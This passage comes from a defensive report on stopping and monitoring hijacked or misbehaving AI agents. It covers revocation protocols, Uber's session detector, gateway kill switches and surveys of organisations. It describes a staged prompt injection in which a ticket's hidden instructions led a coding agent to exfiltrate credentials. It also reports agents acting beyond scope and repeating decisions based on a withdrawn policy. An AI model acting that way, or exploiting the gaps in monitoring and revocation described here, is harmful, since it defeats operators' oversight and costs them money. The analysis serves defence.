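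Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore records which authority each job relies on. Some jobs can run on either the support agent's authority or the returns desk's, and others need both. When the shop withdraws the support agent's authority, a job that needs both has to stop. A job that could run on either may continue, but only after an explicit switch to the returns desk's authority, which must still be valid. The switch can't change the job or widen what it is allowed to do.

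Checking each system separately can also miss work in transit. The gateway may accurately report that it has nothing left to send, and the refund system that it has nothing waiting, while a refund is still on its way between them. To catch this, the protocol gives every handover its own identifier and matches the sender's list with the receiver's. Comparing totals would be less reliable, because one missing message and one unexpected message would cancel out.

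The answer is "quiet" only if the shop can account for every system on its list. It is "not quiet" if a known job still relies on the withdrawn authority, and "cannot tell" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Even when the answer is "quiet", refunds that the payment system accepted before the cut-off stay paid unless someone reverses them.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. The most informative ones started with a worker that already had an action scheduled and differed only in how the researchers tried to stop it.

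| What the researchers did | Scheduled action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received confirmation | Went ahead in both cases |
| Also withdrew the authority at its source | Went ahead in the one case |
| Also blocked the old authority where the action takes effect | Refused in both cases |

The block also held after a restart and against a program that had opened its copy of the rules before the revocation. A separately written checker agreed with the expected result in all 17 cases. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified, with digital fingerprints recalculated to match.

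The test ran locally, with no real queue or payment company, so it supports little beyond the protocol's logic. In practice, the hard part would be getting outside providers to report which jobs they had accepted and confirm that they had blocked the rest, because many firms have no leverage to demand that evidence.

An agent's notes can also remain in use after a revocation. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still contained a policy that the operator had withdrawn. Some followed the policy, made an unsafe decision and recorded it in a journal. In 42 of 62 such runs, a second agent repeated the decision when asked a routine question, although it had never retrieved the withdrawn policy. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13 of 62. A shop that replaces a hijacked agent should therefore be careful about giving the replacement the old agent's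 notes.

### Isolating the support agent at 11 p.m.

Suppose the online shop has grown to eight gateways behind two receivers. At 11 p.m. the security team isolates a hijacked support agent that has been issuing $49 refunds. Both receivers acknowledge the revocation, and the team's screen shows "delivered".

One receiver can't reach its four gateways, as in the experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang. The agent keeps sending calls, and some reach gateways that haven't installed the block. If the gateways share a count of the agent's refunds, the $600 hourly budget still applies, so the agent can issue up to 12 more refunds, or $588, by midnight. A team that asked for gateway receipts would find four missing. It could then take those gateways out of service or have the refund system reject the agent.

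Another refund left a working gateway a fraction of a second before 11. Khan's gate would have blocked it if it had arrived after the cancellation, but can't recall it now. For a moment, the refund appears in neither the gateway's pending requests nor the refund queue, so the team has to match the refunds the gateway forwarded with those the refund system received. This shop pays out only at midnight, so the team can still stop the payment. If the shop paid immediately, the team could only record the loss and try to recover the money.

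The revocation doesn't stop the refunds already in the queue. The team could cancel the whole midnight payout, but that would also stop refunds from the other 39 agents, which add about 468 an hour to the same queue, nearly all for customers who are owed the money. A block at the payout, as in Zhu and Wang's protocol, can instead hold just the refunds that rely on the isolated agent's authority. If a supervisor with the power to approve one of these refunds has separately checked it, the shop can reissue it for the same amount on the supervisor's authority.

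### What the operator has to see

Surapani and colleagues include a useful question in their checklist for reviewers: does revoking a task stop calls that are pending or in flight, or only those that start afterwards? To answer it for a particular agent, an operator needs to see that:

- every gateway on a current list has confirmed the block, since a gateway missing from the list won't show up as a missing receipt;
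- the systems the agent could change show no new action by it during a stated period, according to their own records;
- every call that a gateway released before the block has a known outcome;
- every queued job, reservation, scheduled task and delegated credential that came from the agent has ended, or now runs on someone else's valid authority.

In three of the 20 normal live runs by Liu, Yu and Zhang, the agent made no further calls after the revocation, so those runs couldn't show whether the block worked. Whether or not the agent makes more calls, the operator can test the block by sending a harmless call with the revoked token through each gateway and checking that the call fails.

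If any of this evidence is missing, the status is "cannot tell", no matter how long ago the team pressed stop. The shop therefore keeps the disputed refunds out of the midnight payout until someone has accounted for them.

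## Deployed systems and surveys of organisations

Uber has published a detailed record of a deployed detector that monitors AI agents. About half of its alerts were false, and the number of attacks it missed is unknown. Other sources provide weaker evidence. Vendors' documentation describes how their gateways quarantine an agent, but not how well this works, and the 2026 surveys report what respondents believe about their own organisations.

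### Ten months of alerts at Uber

ADR, the detector that reads whole agent sessions, had been running at Uber for over ten months when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. It covered more than 7,200 company MacBooks and over 10,000 sessions a day. It sends suspicious sessions to a queue, where analysts sort them into three groups.

| Analysts' judgement | Share of alerts | Common case |
|---|---|---|
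| Real and harmful | 34% | A password or key that left the company's network |
| Real but harmless in intent | 17% | Uber's own security staff testing its defences |
| False alarm | 49% | A complex session, such as analysing a large body of code |

Half of ADR's alerts were right, compared with fewer than 1% in the earlier worked example, where one session in 10,000 was an attack. This is probably mainly because most of what ADR finds isn't rare. According to the paper, leaks of credentials and data are relatively common at Uber, while other kinds of attack are exceedingly rare. Many of those leaks were accidental.

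The 34% is therefore weak evidence of how ADR would do against a hijacked agent. Both attacks that the paper describes ADR catching at Uber were staged. One was an internal hacking exercise, and the other copied a published attack in which a malicious email automatically created a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee's coding agent read the ticket, it collected credentials from the laptop and sent them out. ADR flagged the injection, the credential access and the outgoing data.

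The paper reports alerts as percentages, not counts, so the false positive rate per session is unknown. The percentages are consistent with ADR raising 100 alerts a day, of which 49 would be false (about 0.5% of sessions), but also with 10 alerts a day, which would make the rate about 0.05%.

The number of attacks ADR missed at Uber is also unknown, because analysts judged only the sessions it had flagged. ADR missed a third of the attacks on its developers' benchmark. If it did the same at Uber, and one session in 10,000 were an attack, an analyst would have to read about 30,000 cleared sessions to find one missed attack. Measuring the miss rate with staged attacks takes less work, since the team knows how many it launched, but this only tests for attacks the team has thought of.

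### Why Uber started blocking leaks

The sensor on each laptop collects sessions once an hour, so half an hour passes on average before analysis of an action begins. Most sessions are probably over by then, since tasks in ADR's benchmark took an average of 28.5 tool calls, or under two and a half minutes at five seconds a call.

Collecting data more often would put little load on the laptops. Each run takes 0.182 seconds, so a run every minute would take about 11 seconds an hour. But the detector would often evaluate unfinished sessions, and someone would still have to act on the alert.

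This delay mattered most for leaked credentials. ADR found hundreds of serious cases in 26 categories, and Uber had the teams that owned the credentials replace them. Analysts could not review all the alerts by hand. By the time an alert appeared, the credential had often already left the network, and Uber could not recall it from an outside company's server.

In late 2025 the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code introduced hooks, which let a firm run its own program at set points in an agent's work. Uber's hook, which doesn't use a language model, scans each prompt before it goes to the agent for text that has the format of a known type of key or is random enough to be one. If it finds any, it can block the prompt.

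Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, the hook flagged 212 different credentials, of which 206 (97.2%) were real. Even at 200,000 sessions, six false alarms would be about one per 33,000, below the one in 15,000 that the earlier example required. The actual rate of false interruptions could be higher, because the paper counts unique credentials and the same harmless string may have blocked several prompts. The number of leaks the hook missed is unknown.

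Still, this is a good result for such a simple check, but it depends on keys being easy to recognise. Li and colleagues warn that simple checks fail when detecting an attack requires understanding what a tool does or what company policy allows.

### Sensors on the machine or a gateway on the network

Li and colleagues thought a gateway would be easier to build but decided against it. It would have required changes to the agent software, and they considered it incompatible with streaming, in which a model's reply arrives piece by piece. It would also have missed much of the context that the sensor records, including a list of the MCP servers and software packages on each laptop. After an incident like the malicious LiteLLM release, a firm could use that list to quickly find the machines that had installed the release.

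The strongest argument for a gateway is that it can block a call, whereas an hourly sensor can only report it. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that 91% of organisations learn what an agent did only after it has acted, and that 23% enforce AI security at the point of action. Netskope, which distributes the report, sells that kind of enforcement. Apart from its hook, Uber's system also detects what an agent did only after it has acted.

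A gateway can also cover agents that don't run on an employee's laptop. In the Drift theft, the chat agent belonged to a vendor, and the intruder used its tokens from rented servers. A sensor on Cloudflare's laptops would have recorded none of this activity, but all of the intruder's calls reached Salesforce's API. ADR's sensor also supports only three coding tools, so each new tool needs new code, and an update that changes the file format could stop the sensor from reading a tool's files.

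The sensor's records are also less reliable than a gateway's, because a gateway keeps its log where the agent cannot access it. The sensor depends on files that the agent's own software writes, on a machine where the agent may be able to change them.

Uber used the sensor for investigations and the hook for blocking. Li and colleagues name real-time prevention at an MCP gateway as future work. The best choice depends on where the agent works. The online shop should start with a gateway, because its support agent has a narrow job and does everything through APIs. A firm whose programmers use coding agents gets more from a sensor, because much of the agents' work involves local files and commands that never pass through a gateway.

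### What one commercial gateway offers

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, documentation for a commercial gateway, describes two policies that work together. Rogue Agent Detection flags suspicious traffic, and Agent Kill Switch blocks an agent after a person decides to quarantine it. A firm attaches both to a model proxy, the server through which its agents reach a language model.

The detector has built-in definitions for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and prompt injection. A firm can add its own rules by describing them in a prompt, which suggests that a language model evaluates the traffic. The product's term for all of these is "anomalies", but setup doesn't involve a baseline of the agent's normal calls. Without any rules, the policy forwards every request and detects nothing, so the firm has to add at least one. A firm that forgot to do this would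 get no alerts and might take their absence to mean there were no problems.

By default, the detector waits an hour before repeating an alert for the same agent, type of anomaly and verdict. This gives staff fewer alerts to read, but a support agent that leaked ten customers' addresses in an hour might trigger only one alert, so the number of alerts doesn't show the size of the problem.

A reviewer sees the history of an agent's flags and can quarantine the agent, clear the flags or leave the case in the queue. No agent is quarantined without this review, and the reviewer can reverse a quarantine in seconds. AWS, by contrast, favours automatic isolation above a chosen severity. Waiting for a person avoids stopping a harmless agent, but losses can build up overnight. If an alert arrived at 2 a.m. and nobody read it until 8, the shop's hijacked support agent could issue about $3,500 in $49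 refunds, even with its hourly budget.

The quarantine blocks the agent's access to the model, and without a model the agent can't choose its next action. The procedure doesn't revoke the agent's tokens for other systems. A thief who had copied the support agent's token could still call the shop's API without going through the model proxy, and refunds already in the queue would still go out at midnight. The shop would also need a block at its API gateway and another at the payout.

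Both policies identify an agent from its signed token. The firm must register each agent separately and configure the two policies identically so that the agent it flags is the one it blocks. The documentation gives no detection rate or false positive rate, so it shows what a firm can buy but not how well the product works.

### Agents with borrowed credentials

Many firms couldn't use a control like MuleSoft's yet, because their agents have no identity of their own. Postman, which makes tools for building APIs, ran the largest of the surveys, asking nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. According to *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026), three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, and about four in ten haven't worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. About a third give every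 agent its own identity.

When an agent shares an account with ordinary scripts, the firm can't revoke the agent's access without stopping the scripts too. A baseline of the account's activity would also mix the two, which makes a change in either harder to notice.

Postman found more credential sharing at firms that seemed better organised. Among companies that call themselves "API-first", meaning that they design an API before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that aren't API-first at all. The API-first companies also run many more agents, which may partly explain the gap, since firms without agents can't share credentials with them. A comparison limited to firms that run agents would be more informative. Postman cautions that the survey shows only correlation, and that the API-first group skews towards executives, who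 may not know what their teams do day to day.

Postman's main recommendation is to give every agent its own identity, and it sells Passport, a product for controlling agents' access. *Enterprises* (Chehab, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes how Postman used Passport to clean up its own credentials.

Other surveys had similar results, though their sponsors have similar interests. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which found that more than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, commissioned the survey. Okta, which sells identity management, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and fewer than half could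 confidently say where their agents are, what they can access or what they may do.

The recommendation is still sound, since NIST gives the same advice and has nothing to sell. The sponsors' interests are more of a reason to doubt the reported size of the problem than to doubt the remedy.

### How many organisations have had an incident

The share of organisations that report trouble with an agent ranges from about a third to nearly all. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) reports that 41% of organisations say an agent has led to a security incident. The figure is hard to assess because the article's summary does not identify the survey or its sample.

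Reported incident rates depend heavily on the wording. In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 35% of organisations had a confirmed AI-related incident and 24% suspected one, which the survey presents together as 60%. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which asked about "disruptive" incidents, reports the highest rate.

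Akeyless' *2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security* (2026) is based on a survey of 400 security and IT leaders. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports on a survey by Salt Security, and DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes research by Gravitee. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security.

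| Source | What organisations reported | Share | Sponsor and what it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | A confirmed AI-related incident | 35% | Teleport, access to infrastructure |
| Livingston | A security incident that an agent led to | 41% | Not named in the summary |
| Akeyless | An agent that accessed data it shouldn't have | 45% | Akeyless, storage for keys and passwords |
| Radar Digital | Unauthorised operations, known or suspected | 49.8% | Salt Security, API security |
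| DIGIT | An agent security incident | About half | Gravitee, API management |
| Mascellino | An agent that acted beyond its intended scope | 65% | Cequence Security, API security |
| Economist Enterprise | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% | Rubrik, data security and recovery |

An agent that acts beyond its intended scope may do no harm. If the shop's support agent opened a ticket meant for the warehouse, a strict respondent would count it in the 65%, but few people would call it a security incident. The term "disruptive" is even broader, since it could cover an agent that crashed at a busy time.

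These figures are also shares of organisations, not of agents or sessions. If every firm ran 40 agents for a year, each with a 0.11% chance of causing an incident in any month, about 41% of firms would have at least one incident. With 400 agents per firm, a monthly chance of 0.011% per agent would produce the same share. A high share of affected firms is therefore compatible with very reliable agents, and these percentages alone can't be used to calculate the attack rate that a detector's precision depends on.

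Firms can report only the incidents they notice, and according to Pogorelec, fewer than a quarter of respondents to Postman's survey monitor what their agents do. Better monitoring would probably raise the number of reported incidents at first, even if agents behaved no worse.

### Whether firms can cut an agent off

In November 2026, the survey platform Gather asked 214 leaders, on behalf of the company NewCore, how they would stop a misbehaving agent. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two out of three couldn't do it in a single step. This is partly because an agent at most of these companies can sign in with the credentials of the person it works for. Most companies also use three or more sign-in methods, so the same agent can appear under a different identity in each system.

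A single move may not stop an agent completely. A firm that needs four steps but has rehearsed them may contain an agent better than a firm with a single button that leaves queued jobs running. In the controlled tests of stop controls, actions still took effect after the software had reported a cancellation, and a leader who had seen only that report would have answered "yes".

In the survey, companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely to have a switch that shuts agents down in one action. NewCore's chief executive argues that the owner's name belongs in the identity provider, the system that issues and revokes the agent's credentials, so that one action is enough to shut the agent down. That may be right, but the survey doesn't show which came first, the named owners or the switch. A company with only three agents would also find it easy to have both.

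Fewer firms have automated the response. In Salt Security's survey, 17.5% could interrupt an agent automatically and 12.5% fully tracked what their agents did, as Radar Digital reports. When an agent exceeds its scope, 11% of respondents to another Cloud Security Alliance survey block the action automatically, 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. A log entry alone would record the shop's refunds but not prevent them. Only 9% of Postman's respondents have a process for retiring agents, so agents that nobody uses may still have valid credentials.

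*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response averaged 15 hours. In that time, the shop's support agent could make 270,000 calls at its limit of 5 a second, or 3,000 with the cap of 200 an hour. The real average is probably longer, because the survey's figure excludes undetected incidents and the Drift and Medicare cases both took far more than 15 hours.

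Some of the surveys also compared respondents' confidence with what their firms had done or experienced. SecureWorld reports that 94% of respondents in EMA's survey were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. Most of the leaders in Gather's survey were confident that they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of those confident leaders had come across an agent in the previous year that their security team hadn't approved or didn't know about.

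Gather also asked what agents could do without a person's approval and, a few minutes later, what should require it. Half of the leaders named at least one action in both answers, so their agents were already doing something the leaders thought a person should approve. The results again depend on how the question is worded. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while Gather found that agents did most of their work without it at just over a quarter of companies.

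A more useful survey would cover when a firm last cut off a working agent, how long it took, and whether anything the agent had started still went ahead. A firm that follows AWS's advice to rehearse isolation every quarter could provide this information from its own records.
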